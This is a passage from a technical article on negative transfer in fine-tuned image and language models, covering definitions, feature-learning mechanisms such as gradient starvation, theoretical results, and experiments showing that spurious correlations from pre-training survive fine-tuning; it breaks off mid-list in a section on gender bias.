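# Negative transfer from rare and spuriously correlated features in fine-tuned models

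## What are negative transfer, rare features and spuriously correlated features?

Negative transfer is a failure of transfer learning, the practice of reusing what a model learned on one task to help it with another. Today, engineers usually train a neural network on a large general dataset (pre-training) and then continue training it on a smaller dataset for the target task (fine-tuning). Pre-training usually helps, but in negative transfer the final model does worse on the target task than it would have done without pre-training.

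Take a classifier that has to name the species of a bird from a photograph. CUB, a standard dataset for this, covers 200 species with only a few dozen photographs of each, which is very little for a network with millions of weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). ImageNet, the usual dataset for pre-training, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 common classes, according to the survey by Plested and Gedeon (2022), *Deep transfer learning for image classification*. Someone building the bird classifier has these options:

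- Training from scratch: start the network from random weights and train it on the bird photographs alone.
- Linear probing: keep the weights of an ImageNet network frozen and train only a new final layer, which turns the network's output into species names.
- Full fine-tuning: start from the ImageNet weights, add the new final layer, and update everything on the bird photographs.

A small demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows why fine-tuning became the default. With 30 target images, a small network averaged 63.6% test accuracy over eight random seeds when trained from scratch, 69.5% with linear probing and 76.7% with fine-tuning. The from-scratch accuracy also varied far more across seeds (a standard deviation of 6.8 points, against roughly 1 for the other two). During fine-tuning, the pre-trained layers had a learning rate about 30 times smaller than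 the new final layer because large updates from 30 images would damage them, but keeping the updates small also preserves any flaws in those layers.

### Worse than what?

The term "negative transfer" is older than deep learning. In *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, a NIPS 2005 workshop paper, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues studied the effect with a program that predicted whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. The data were 3,966 labelled examples from 21 people. For each target person, they trained the program on between 2 and 32 of that person's own decisions plus all the decisions of one or more other people, and compared it with a standard program trained only on the target person's decisions. The added data helped when the people were similar, but when they were too different, the program did worse than the standard one. Both effects shrank as the number of examples from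 the target person increased. Other researchers later found similar harm with several sources at once and with imbalanced data, as Shao, Zhang and Wang (2025) recount in *Attention Residual Fusion Network with Contrast for Source-free Domain Adaptation*.

An exact definition took longer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, supplied one. Write S for the source data, T for the target data, A for a learning algorithm, and R for the expected error on the target task of the model that A produces. Negative transfer occurs when

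R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

where ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data. The left side minus the right side is the negative transfer gap, and a positive gap means harm.

It matters that the same A appears on both sides. If one compared a fine-tuned network with the best bird classifier that anyone could build from bird photographs alone, a shortfall might come from the weaker algorithm rather than from ImageNet. For fine-tuning, the natural baseline under this definition is the same architecture trained from scratch on the same photographs, without ImageNet. One must still choose how long to train. Random weights can need a longer training schedule to catch up with pre-trained ones, so a fixed training budget favours the pre-trained network, as Yadav (2026) points out in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* A larger budget for the from-scratch model will tend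 to reveal more negative transfer.

Negative transfer also depends on the amount of labelled target data, so Wang and colleagues describe it as relative. With no labelled bird photographs, the target-only model is close to guessing and almost any pre-training beats it. When there are many, the target-only model is already strong, and pre-training on a source that differs even slightly from the target could make the result worse.

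Recent results on whole tasks range from no benefit to measurable harm when fine-tuned models are compared with models trained from scratch. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned forecasting models had lower squared error than the from-scratch model in only 3 of 35 comparisons, all three on one weather dataset. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) reports that fine-tuned GPT-2 language models had no consistent advantage over the same architecture trained from scratch in predicting the next step of a business process.

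*Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (2025) reports a clearer case of harm and gives a cause. Its networks estimate the properties of simulated universes. The researchers pre-trained them on simulations with massless neutrinos, where the networks learned to associate certain patterns with σ8, a measure of how strongly matter clumps together. In the target simulations, neutrinos have mass, and changing that mass affects the data in much the same way as changing σ8. For one way of summarising the data, the fine-tuned network had to unlearn some of its associations, and it had larger errors on both σ8 and neutrino mass than a network trained directly on the target simulations.

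Other work compares the fine-tuned model with the pre-trained model before any fine-tuning. Nair and Tao (2026), in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, define negative transfer as a decline in performance after fine-tuning, often to below the untuned model's score. They fine-tuned small language models on 10,000 maths problems. SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million weights, got 11.5% of the OrcaMath problems right before full fine-tuning and 9.2% afterwards. Full fine-tuning caused this failure. LoRA, which trains a small add-on while the original weights stay frozen, raised the same model's score to 14.8%. A language model trained from scratch on 10,000 problems would presumably get almost none right, so even the fully fine-tuned model would probably show strongly positive transfer under Wang and colleagues' definition.

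Negative transfer can also be measured by comparing models with different pre-training. In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed from ImageNet the classes that most harmed a given target task, pre-trained again, and trained a new final layer on the frozen weights. Accuracy on a dataset of cat and dog breeds rose from 83.41% to 87.59%. On Birdsnap, a dataset of 500 bird species, accuracy rose only from 38.42% to 39.19%, and pre-training only on a hand-picked set of relevant classes was far worse, at 26.74%. So parts of ImageNet reduced accuracy on these tasks, though pre-training on all of ImageNet may still have been much better than no pre-training.

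Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, varied the amount of pre-training instead. After instruction tuning, the language model OLMo-1B scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks when it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) rather than 2.3 trillion. They did not see this drop in the 7-billion-weight version with up to 3 trillion tokens. Yadav uses the term negative transfer only for comparisons between pre-trained models, in that case a network with and without an extra stage of training on computer-rendered scenes. None of these comparisons shows whether the pre-trained model is worse than one with no pre-training, which the formal definition requires.

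### Averages can hide spoiled images

Suppose that two bird classifiers, one trained from scratch and one fine-tuned from ImageNet, face the same 1,000 test photographs, with these invented results:

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model right | 620 | 30 | 650 |
| From-scratch model wrong | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

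Pre-training raised accuracy from 65% to 82%, so the negative transfer gap is minus 17 percentage points, and the averages alone reveal no problem. But there was per-example negative transfer on 30 photographs, which the fine-tuned model got wrong and the from-scratch model got right.

*Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (Yang, Huang and Wei, 2023) starts from a count of this kind. On 3.08% of the CUB test images, their model trained from scratch was right and their fine-tuned model was wrong. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), similarly separates the effect of transferred knowledge on a task overall from its effect on individual instances.

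Some of the 30 could be due to chance. Two copies of the same network trained from different random weights will usually disagree on some borderline photographs, and each will get a few right that the other gets wrong. Attributing a wrong answer to pre-training therefore takes many training runs.

Jain and colleagues did this on a large scale, though with differently pre-trained models as the comparison. They trained 7,540 models, each on ImageNet with a random selection of classes missing, and adapted each one to the target task. For every test image, they subtracted the average output of the models that had not seen a given ImageNet class from the average output of those that had. A negative difference means that the class hurts the prediction for that image. For example, they found that the ImageNet class "sorrel horse" hurt the prediction for a photograph of a dog, which their standard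 model often labelled a horse. When they removed that class from the pre-training data, the model labelled the photograph correctly more often.

### Weak features and misleading ones

An image network computes its answer in layers. A feature is a pattern for which the network computes a number, such as an edge or a blob of colour in the early layers, or something closer to a wing or a wheel in the later ones. A channel is a detector for one feature, applied across the whole image to give a coarse map of where that feature occurs. A patch is a small region of the image, and the values of all the channels at that region together represent it. A concept is a part or property that a person could name, such as a bird's neck. Yang and colleagues assume that each patch usually corresponds to one concept, which is only roughly true because a patch can easily include parts of a neck, a wing and a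 twig.

A rare feature matters for the target task, but pre-training developed it poorly because the pre-training data seldom required it. Imagine someone who has spent years sorting photographs into birds, dogs and lorries. This person spots a bird at once and has never had a reason to look at the colour of its throat. Give them two species that differ only there, and the years of practice are little help. Yang and colleagues put necks and tails in this category for ImageNet models. In their notation, a rare feature is a slice Fʳ of the network's features that ought to weigh heavily in the decision and yet gives the correct label y about the same probability as some wrong label y′:

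p(y | Fʳ) ≈ p(y′ | Fʳ).

Yang and colleagues attribute the negative transfer to the fine-tuned network's strong features rather than to its weak throat feature. A network trained from scratch also starts without a usable throat feature, but it has no other usable features either, so training can build whichever ones separate the species. On their account, the fine-tuned network starts with excellent features for other parts of the bird, so it relies on those instead of the throat.

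A spuriously correlated feature is one that often appeared with a label in the training data but isn't part of what makes the label correct. Suppose that most pre-training pictures of one kind of finch show it at a bird feeder, so the network comes to rely on the feeder to identify the finch. When a picture in the target data shows another species at a feeder, the fine-tuned classifier gives the correct label y much less probability than the finch label y′, or p(y | F) ≪ p(y′ | F), where F is the set of features in the picture. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) called it bias transfer when such a reliance persists after fine-tuning, in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* The neutrino case only partly fits this definition, because the association was correct in the pre-training simulations and became misleading only in the target ones.

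Fixing negative transfer means strengthening rare features and reducing the influence of spuriously correlated ones. A method that does one well may not do the other at all.

*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) divides bias in a somewhat similar way, into spurious correlations with a sensitive attribute and underrepresentation of a group. Underrepresentation concerns which examples the data contain, so it is not quite the same as the rarity of a feature, which depends on what the labels require the network to tell apart. A network trained on a million images of birds could still fail to develop a feature for throats if every image were labeled just "bird".

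### Neighbouring problems

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss, during fine-tuning, of something useful that the pre-trained model had. Rare and spurious features cause nearly the opposite problem, in which a flaw survives fine-tuning. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clear case of forgetting, in which fine-tuning a language model on one task generally lowered its score on a quite different task, relative to the pre-trained model. Freezing the components that both tasks shared recovered part of the loss. Freezing would not help a bird classifier misled by feeders, and it would preserve the error if it covered the components responsible. Nair and Tao's definition of negative transfer blurs this distinction because it also covers declines on general benchmarks.

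Overfitting means learning patterns that occur only by chance in a small training set. It can happen without pre-training, and a network trained from scratch is often more prone to it. An overfitted model is usually more accurate on its training images than on new ones, whereas negative transfer is a difference in accuracy between two models on the same new images. The two problems can make each other worse. Plested and Gedeon warn that a network whose pre-trained features do not suit the task could be more likely to overfit.

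Spurious correlations can also enter through the fine-tuning data. If one species in the bird photographs appears only at feeders, even a model trained from scratch can learn to identify that species by the feeder. The obvious fix is to clean the photographs. Salman and colleagues describe a researcher who cleans a small set of animal pictures by removing the link between backgrounds and labels and making sure that every relevant subgroup has enough examples. The researcher then downloads a biased pre-trained model, believing that the careful target dataset will prevent the model's biases from carrying over.

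The separation is less clear when both datasets contain the same correlation. This may well happen with feeders, since people photograph garden birds there. The from-scratch model and the fine-tuned model may then fail on the same pictures. Those pictures are among the 150 that both models get wrong, so a count of per-example negative transfer excludes them, even if pre-training contributed to the errors.

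## Why does fine-tuning leave the flaws of pre-trained features in place?

Fine-tuning changes a network in response to its errors on the target training data, so it does not correct flaws that cause no errors there. Those flaws can still cause errors on new photographs. Fine-tuning also does little to strengthen weak features when stronger ones already classify the training photographs correctly, because few errors remain to drive further changes.

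### Weights that the target data cannot reach

Salman and colleagues explain why a spurious feature can persist with the example of a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Write x for the input features, w for the weights and w·x for the score. A positive score means label 1 and a negative score means label 0. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, goes through the target examples and moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss (the measure of error). For the usual logistic loss, the gradient on one example with correct label y is

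(σ(w·x) − y) x,

where σ turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is a single number, so every step adds some multiple of the example's own input x to the weights. The squared loss has a gradient of the same form. After any number of steps, the weights therefore equal the source weights plus a weighted sum of the target inputs. In mathematical terms, the change lies in the span of the target inputs. If a direction v is orthogonal to all of them (v·x = 0 for every target input), then w·v is exactly what it was before fine-tuning.

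When there are fewer target examples than input features, fine-tuning a linear classifier always leaves its weights unchanged in some directions. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 input features, so a linear classifier on raw pixels, fine-tuned on 6,000 photographs, would keep its pre-trained weights in at least 144,528 directions.

Take a classifier with just two features. The first is +1 for a thick beak and −1 for a thin one, and the second is 1 if there is a bird feeder in the picture and 0 if there isn't. Pre-training on finches, which mostly appeared at feeders, left the weights (1, 3). The target task is to tell a thick-beaked species from a thin-beaked one, and none of the target photographs shows a feeder. Every target input is then (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so fine-tuning can change only the beak weight. Say that it grows to 2. The fine-tuned weights are (2, 3), while a classifier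 trained from scratch, starting at zero, might end at (2, 0). Both get every target photograph right. Now comes a new photograph of the thin-beaked species at a feeder, with input (−1, 1). The fine-tuned classifier gives it −2 + 3 = +1, which is wrong, and the from-scratch classifier gives it −2, which is right. (A from-scratch classifier that started from random weights would keep a random feeder weight, but usually a small one, and as often negative as positive.)

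Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, does shrink the feeder weight. Under plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies the weight by 0.999995. After 25,000 steps about 88% of it remains, so it falls from 3 to 2.65, and the new photograph still gets a positive score if the beak weight ends at 2. But image models usually train with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. At the common setting of 0.9, momentum makes the steps about ten times larger in effect. Only about 29% of the feeder weight would then remain after 25,000 steps, and the classifier would get the photograph right.

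So weight decay can help if fine-tuning runs long enough, but fine-tuning on a small dataset is often too short. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues fine-tuned on 970 photographs of cats and dogs for 25 passes in batches of 256, which is about 100 steps. With their learning rate of 0.005 and decay of 0.00005, weight decay would shrink an unused weight by less than 0.1%, even with momentum.

A single training photograph of the thin-beaked species at a feeder would reduce the feeder weight far more than weight decay does. The classifier with weights (2, 3) assigns the wrong label a probability of 73% on that photograph, so one plain SGD step at a learning rate of 0.01 would lower the feeder weight by about 0.0073, nearly 500 times what weight decay removes in a step.

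The two-feature example keeps the old classifier, whereas engineers usually train a new output layer. A new layer that starts at zero would solve the problem if the network had separate channels for beaks and feeders, because it would never put weight on a feeder channel that is always 0 in the target data. But pre-training may have mixed the two. Suppose a frozen channel computes beak + 3 × feeder, because both were correlated with the finch label. On the target photographs this channel matches beak shape perfectly, so the new output layer gives it some positive weight a. For the thin-beaked bird at a feeder, the channel's value is −1 + 3 = 2 and the score is 2a, which has the wrong sign for every positive a, so training the output layer for longer would not help.

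The span argument also extends to very wide networks. *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (Karakida and Akaho, 2021) studies the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which the network is infinitely wide and its weights move so little that its output is effectively a linear function of them. Training on a new task then changes the weights only by a combination of the output's gradients at the new training inputs. The prediction for another input changes only to the extent that its gradient overlaps with those gradients, and if there is no overlap, it stays the same as before fine-tuning.

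### Why weak features stay weak

A rare feature occurs in the target data, so its weight gets a gradient, but the gradient may be very small. Suppose a frozen network's wing-pattern channel has values of +1 and −1, but its throat-colour channel has values of only +0.1 and −0.1 because pre-training hardly developed it. Both channels have the sign of the correct label on every target training photograph, so they predict it equally well.

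In linear probing, the gradient for each weight in the new output layer is the error times the channel's value, so the two weights, starting from zero, grow in the ratio 10 to 1. The channel values also differ by a factor of 10, so the contributions to the score, each a weight times a value, are in the ratio 100 to 1. If the weights reach 4 and 0.4, the wing contributes 4 and the throat contributes 0.04. Suppose the correct label for a new photograph is positive and the throat channel is right (+0.1), but an odd camera angle has turned the wing channel slightly negative, to −0.05. The score is −0.2 + 0.04 = −0.16, so the classifier wrongly labels the photograph negative.

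The numbers in this example are invented, and the result depends on the two features being interchangeable in training. If the wing pattern were misleading on some training photographs, the errors on those would keep increasing the throat weight. Rescaling all the channels to the same size before training the output layer would also remove the imbalance here. With a real rare feature, rescaling could also amplify noise, since a poorly developed channel is probably unreliable as well as weak.

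Networks trained from scratch also rely heavily on some features and neglect others that predict the label as well or better. One form of this is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn only the simplest features that solve a task. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a dataset with one simple feature and several complex ones. A single threshold on the simple feature predicts the label with 95% accuracy, the most the noise allows. The complex features predict the label perfectly, but the classes alternate in seven bands along each one. Fully connected networks relied exclusively on the simple feature and had a 5% error rate on new data. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not lower the error.

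Much of the early evidence for simplicity bias came from partly artificial datasets such as coloured digits. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that the bias can do harm when one group of examples is more complex for the model than another, even if the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

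Gradient starvation is a more specific mechanism. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term for frequent features that prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. In bird terms, suppose that every photograph of a species shows its wing bar, a fraction λ of them also show its red throat, and neither feature occurs in any other species. Training stops when the network gives every photograph of the species a probability of at least 1 − δ. They proved that a picture showing only the throat then gets a probability of at most

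1 / (1 + (δ / (1 − δ))^λ).

If the throat is visible in 10% of the photographs and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the bound is 72%. If it is visible in 1% of them, the bound is 52%, barely above chance, even though a red throat identifies the species with certainty. The throat's weight can grow only on photographs that show the throat. Those photographs also show the wing bar, so once the network is confident from the wing bar alone, almost no error remains to increase the throat's weight.

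The proof requires strong assumptions, including a network with one hidden layer, two linearly separable classes and neurons that initially respond to only one class. But Tachet des Combes and colleagues found an extreme version of the effect in a standard deep network. They brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in the training photographs. The network then correctly classified every test photograph altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones.

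*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition based on the strength of features rather than their frequency. One feature starves another if making it stronger lowers the trained network's response to the other. The paper proves that this happens in the NTK regime with two classes, two features of unequal strength that are slightly coupled, and the usual cross-entropy loss with weight decay. In its formula for the trained network, the response to a feature includes the square of the feature's strength, and the same squaring turned 10 to 1 into 100 to 1 in the throat example. (The match is loose, because the paper's features are orthogonal directions in the data and not single channels.)

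The paper's remedy is spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs. In the equations, the feature strengths then cancel, so the strong feature no longer slows the learning of the weak one. This may not always be desirable, because starvation can keep a network from overfitting on weaker features when the dominant feature is as reliable in the test data as in training.

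These studies did not look at fine-tuning, but their results probably apply to it. Starvation during pre-training would explain why some features are still underdeveloped when fine-tuning begins. The wing and body features are already strong by then, so the model can use them to fit most of the target photographs quickly, leaving little error to drive the development of a throat feature.

### When pre-training raises the average error

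The examples so far concern individual photographs. Theorists have also proved that pre-training can lead to worse average performance than training from scratch, though their proofs cover only quite restricted models.

Karakida and Akaho derived one such condition in the NTK regime. They trained a network on a source function and then on a target function, with the same distribution of inputs and no noise in the labels. Let ρ be the similarity of the two functions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When there are many more source examples than target examples, the target error after sequential training, divided by the error from the target data alone, is approximately

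2(1 − ρ).

Pre-training removes 80% of the error when the correlation ρ between the source and target functions is 0.9, makes no difference at ρ = 0.5, and doubles the error at ρ = 0. The network starts fine-tuning with the source function almost fully learned, so it has to learn the difference between the two functions from the few target examples. When the functions have little in common, that difference is larger than the target function itself.

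They also found that pre-training can hurt when the two functions are identical. This happens if the source dataset is much smaller than the target dataset, because pre-training then gives fine-tuning a poor starting point.

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, go beyond the NTK regime to a small convolutional network whose features change substantially during training. Each input has two patches. One contains only random noise and the other contains a signal, which is u + v₁ in the source task and u + v₂ in the target task (with the sign giving the label). So u is what the tasks share. They copied a fraction α of the filters from the trained source network, initialised the rest at random, and trained all of them on the target task. With N₁ source and N₂ target examples, and noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, success depends on the ratio

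(α²N₁²‖u‖⁴/σ₁⁴ + N₂²‖u + v₂‖⁴/σ₂⁴) / (α²N₁σ₂²/σ₁² + N₂).

The ratio's numerator measures signal and its denominator measures noise. If the ratio is large enough compared with the number of dimensions in a patch, the error on new data is near the best possible. If the ratio is too small, the error stays well above that. Setting α to 0 gives the condition for training from scratch.

When the tasks share nothing, u is 0 and the copied filters add nothing to the numerator, but they still add α²N₁σ₂²/σ₁² to the denominator. With 1,000 source examples, 100 target examples, equal noise and half the filters copied (sizes that Yuan and colleagues used in one of their simulations), the denominator rises from 100 to 350, so the ratio is 3.5 times smaller than with training from scratch. More source data would make it smaller still. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the inherited weights.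 Training on plentiful source data makes the filters large, and large filters that do not respond to the target signal amplify the target noise.

The proof assumes two layers, noise orthogonal to the signal, very high-dimensional inputs, and a small initialisation and learning rate. Yuan and colleagues describe the conditions for harm as very stringent. In simulations, copying filters lowered accuracy when the shared signal was zero. But in their comparisons of real image classifiers with different amounts of source data, copying filters raised accuracy in every case, by 0.6 to about 14 percentage points. They have therefore not shown this kind of harm outside simulated data.

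*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks that still learn features, unlike those in the NTK regime. Its exact formulas are for two-layer linear networks whose inputs are random with no preferred direction and whose labels are linear functions of the inputs. The paper uses "fine-tuning" to mean linear probing.

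With unlimited source data, pre-training strengthens the one input direction that matters for the source task and keeps the other directions. Linear probing then never does worse than a linear predictor trained on the target data alone, and does better whenever the two tasks overlap. With limited source data, pre-training also strengthens directions that fit the source sample by chance. Linear probing can then do worse than the predictor trained on the target data alone, especially if target data are plentiful.

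The most relevant result for rare features concerns extremely strong feature learning, where the network keeps a single direction and loses all others. With enough source data, the error from linear probing is 1 − α², where α here is the alignment between the two tasks, and more target data cannot reduce it. The baseline error is 1 − ν, where ν is the number of target examples divided by the number of input dimensions (up to 1). If the alignment is 0.5, the error with pre-training stays at 0.75, and the baseline has a lower error once there is more than one target example for every four input dimensions. Linear probing cannot recover a feature that pre-training has removed completely, even if many target examples contain it.

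Lauditi and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks whose features could keep training on the target task. Pre-training on a linear function helped the networks learn a quadratic one, but pre-training on a fifth-degree polynomial did not. The researchers attribute the lack of benefit to inherited high-degree components that the quadratic task did not need. On images from two pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, pre-training with 10,000 examples lowered the error on a 200-example target task at every strength of feature learning they tried.

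These theories seem to give conflicting results about source data: more of it worsens the harm in Yuan and colleagues' model when the tasks share nothing, but prevents harm in most of Lauditi and colleagues' linear analysis. The difference is probably due in part to what the target network inherits. Karakida and Akaho keep the source network's output layer, and Yuan and colleagues copy filters that stay attached to the same output label, so the target network starts with the source network's predictions and has to overcome them. Lauditi and colleagues' linear analysis keeps only the features and trains a new output layer. A bird classifier built from an ImageNet network also gets a new output layer, so its risk of inheriting wrong predictions wholesale is likely lower than the models of Karakida and Akaho and of Yuan and colleagues suggest.

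### What changes when every layer trains

The span argument is weaker for full fine-tuning of a deep network, but its cause remains. The gradient for each layer's weights is still an error signal multiplied by the inputs to that layer, so a step can change the weights only along directions that the target data activate. But those inputs change as the earlier layers train. Channels also share weights, and the edges and colours of a feeder also appear in fences and branches. Fine-tuning on photographs without feeders can therefore alter the network's response to feeders. No training error depends on the feeder, so any such change is a by-product and could strengthen or weaken the response. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, planted biases carried over less under full fine-tuning than under linear probing.

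The important change for rare features is that full fine-tuning can make a faint throat channel stronger and more accurate, whereas linear probing can only give it more weight. But full fine-tuning may not do this by default. If the wing and throat channels start at scales 1 and 0.1 as before, but the scales now train along with the output weights, the gradient on each scale is proportional to its output weight, and vice versa. Both features then grow by the same factor at every step, and their contributions stay at exactly 100 to 1. Had both started at the same small scale, as they might in a network trained from scratch, they would have ended up equal. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' account of why the from-scratch network can build a throat feature. As in linear probing, the features would stop growing in proportion if the wing were misleading in some training photographs.

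Measurements show that deep networks keep much of what they start with when they are fine-tuned. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned with networks trained from scratch. On a dataset of real-world photographs, the distance from the pre-trained weights was about 165 for the fine-tuned networks and about 797 for the networks trained from scratch. When they averaged the weights of two fine-tuned networks in various proportions, the resulting networks also performed well. Averages of two networks trained from scratch performed badly, even when both had started from the same random weights. So the fine-tuned networks had stayed in one region of good solutions around the pre-trained weights.

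Fine-tuning changed the features in later layers more than those in early ones. On chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues measured the similarity between the fine-tuned and pre-trained networks' features on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell steadily from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last block. A flaw in the early layers, such as a poor response to some texture or colour, therefore seems more likely to survive than one in the later layers, where features are more specialised. Similarity is only indirect evidence that a flaw survives, though, because a small change in the weights could correct it.

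Most of the cases of per-example negative transfer they examined were ambiguous images, while the images that only the fine-tuned network got right included many easy ones. This suggests that a good part of it happens on borderline cases. But when they fine-tuned a second copy from the same pre-trained weights, it made very similar mistakes, which would be surprising if the errors were just random differences between training runs.

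## Do spurious correlations from pre-training survive fine-tuning?

Spurious correlations from pre-training can survive fine-tuning, even when the target data contradict them. In image experiments from 2022 and 2023, they persisted most when most of the network stayed frozen or the target dataset was small. Rebalancing the target data often weakened them, though one experiment with balanced face data is an important exception. The main study of language models found that most of the bias came from the fine-tuning data.

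### A yellow square on ImageNet's dogs

Salman and colleagues planted a correlation, so they knew what the pre-trained network had learned. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, which cover 118 of the 1,000 classes, and didn't change the labels. This made a yellow square a sign of a dog. They pre-trained one ResNet-18 (a fairly small image network) on this altered ImageNet and another on the ordinary one, then adapted both to a range of target tasks whose training images had no squares.

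The design comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker hides a trigger in the training data and later uses it to make the model fail. The measure, called the attack success rate, comes from there too. Take the test images that the model classifies correctly, add the square to each, and find the share that the model now gets wrong:

ASR = P(C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y),

where C is the classifier, T(x) is the image x with the square added, and y is the correct label. A square could also cause errors just by covering something important, so the evidence lies in the difference between the two pre-trained networks.

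The network from the altered ImageNet had the higher success rate across the target tasks with both linear probing and full fine-tuning, but the difference was smaller with full fine-tuning. It may be smaller still for other networks. When Salman and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with several other architectures, the square still transferred under linear probing, but all of these architectures seemed more robust than ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning.

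They also varied how many dog pictures had the square. More squares made the pre-trained network more sensitive to the square, but the adapted networks showed no clear trend, and a small share of marked pictures was enough for the bias to transfer. This may be because adaptation replaces the output layer, which probably holds much of the link between the square and the dog labels. The detector for the square remains in the earlier layers, and a few pictures may be enough to create it. If so, a correlation that was uncommon in the pre-training data isn't necessarily harmless.

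Finally, they added squares to random target images in all classes, so that the square no longer predicted anything. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but linear probing did not fully remove it. Perhaps the square also disturbs the frozen channels for fur or wheels. If so, the output layer could not fully separate the square from those features, just as it could not separate beak from feeder when one channel mixed them.

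### People, gender and age

Real datasets are unlikely to have yellow squares in the corners of their images, so Salman and colleagues also tested features that occur naturally. From MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they built a source dataset in which dogs appeared with people and cats did not, and a comparison dataset with no people. They then fine-tuned the pre-trained networks on the set of 970 cat and dog photographs, which also contained no people. The network from the biased source remained highly sensitive to people under both linear probing and full fine-tuning.

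The network from the comparison source was also slightly more likely to predict "dog" when people were present, although its training images contained no people. Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in those pictures caused this, which is a reason to compare the two networks rather than look at either one alone.

The experiment with faces was a harder test because some of its target data contradicted the correlation. The source task was to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. In the skewed source dataset, 4,000 of the 5,000 old faces were men and 4,000 of the 5,000 young faces were women. The comparison source dataset had 2,500 faces for each combination of age and gender. Each of the three target datasets had 10,000 other faces, with as many old as young faces within each gender. One was all women, one was 80% women, and one was half women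 and half men.

Gender was useless for predicting age in all three. But in every case, with both linear probing and full fine-tuning, the network pre-trained on the skewed source was more sensitive to gender than the one pre-trained on the balanced source. After training on women only, for example, the network from the skewed source still tended to classify men as old. So a balanced target dataset of 10,000 images did not fully remove the inherited correlation, even when fine-tuning could update every layer.

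### Patterns that ordinary ImageNet networks respond to

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the pre-training data to make the correlation strong. Salman and colleagues then studied unmodified ImageNet, looking for simple patterns that were associated with one class and easy to paste onto other pictures. A round yellow shape made an ImageNet network more likely to predict "tennis ball", a chain-like pattern "chain-link fence", and a hat "cowboy hat".

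They pasted these patterns onto the CIFAR-10 test images, whose ten classes do not include balls, fences or hats. Networks adapted from ImageNet then predicted some classes far too often. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread their predictions almost evenly over the ten classes, as they should, since the test set has the same number of images in each. The fence pattern also skewed the predictions of networks adapted to birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the yellow shape skewed those of networks adapted to aircraft, birds, scenes and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

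This is the most realistic of their experiments, and it includes the comparison with training from scratch that the definition of negative transfer requires. But skewed answers on doctored images are only indirect evidence of harm, and the experiment doesn't count how many individual natural photographs show negative transfer. It is also debatable whether the patterns are spurious in ImageNet, since being round and yellow is a large part of what a tennis ball looks like. The patterns resemble the neutrino case in that respect.

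The bird feeder in this report's examples comes from a similar test by Yang and colleagues. They blurred all of a bird photograph except two patches showing the head and the tail. A network trained from scratch, a linear probe and a fully fine-tuned network all named the species correctly. When they restored another patch showing part of a feeder, the network trained from scratch kept its answer, but the other two switched to a wrong species.

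Yang and colleagues attribute the result to another bird class in ImageNet that often appears with feeders. This is plausible, but the probe is a single, heavily blurred photograph, and a network can produce odd outputs on such an image for other reasons. Counting the feeders in ImageNet's bird classes and repeating the probe on a few hundred photographs would both be good checks.

### How often does it matter?

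Wang and Russakovsky measured how often and under what conditions an inherited correlation makes a difference. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA, so its features were strongly gendered. As controls, they pre-trained three other networks to detect hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 faces to detect one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes.

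Bias here is the false positive rate for women minus the false positive rate for men. A network that wrongly detected earrings on 20% of the women without them and 5% of the men without them would have a bias of 0.15. The gender network ended up no more biased than the most biased control on 7 of the 11 attributes, but more biased on the other 4 (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags).

To see what set the four apart, they ran a regression on 22 observations, with each attribute at its natural correlation with gender and again at an artificial level of 80%. Two factors predicted the extra bias:

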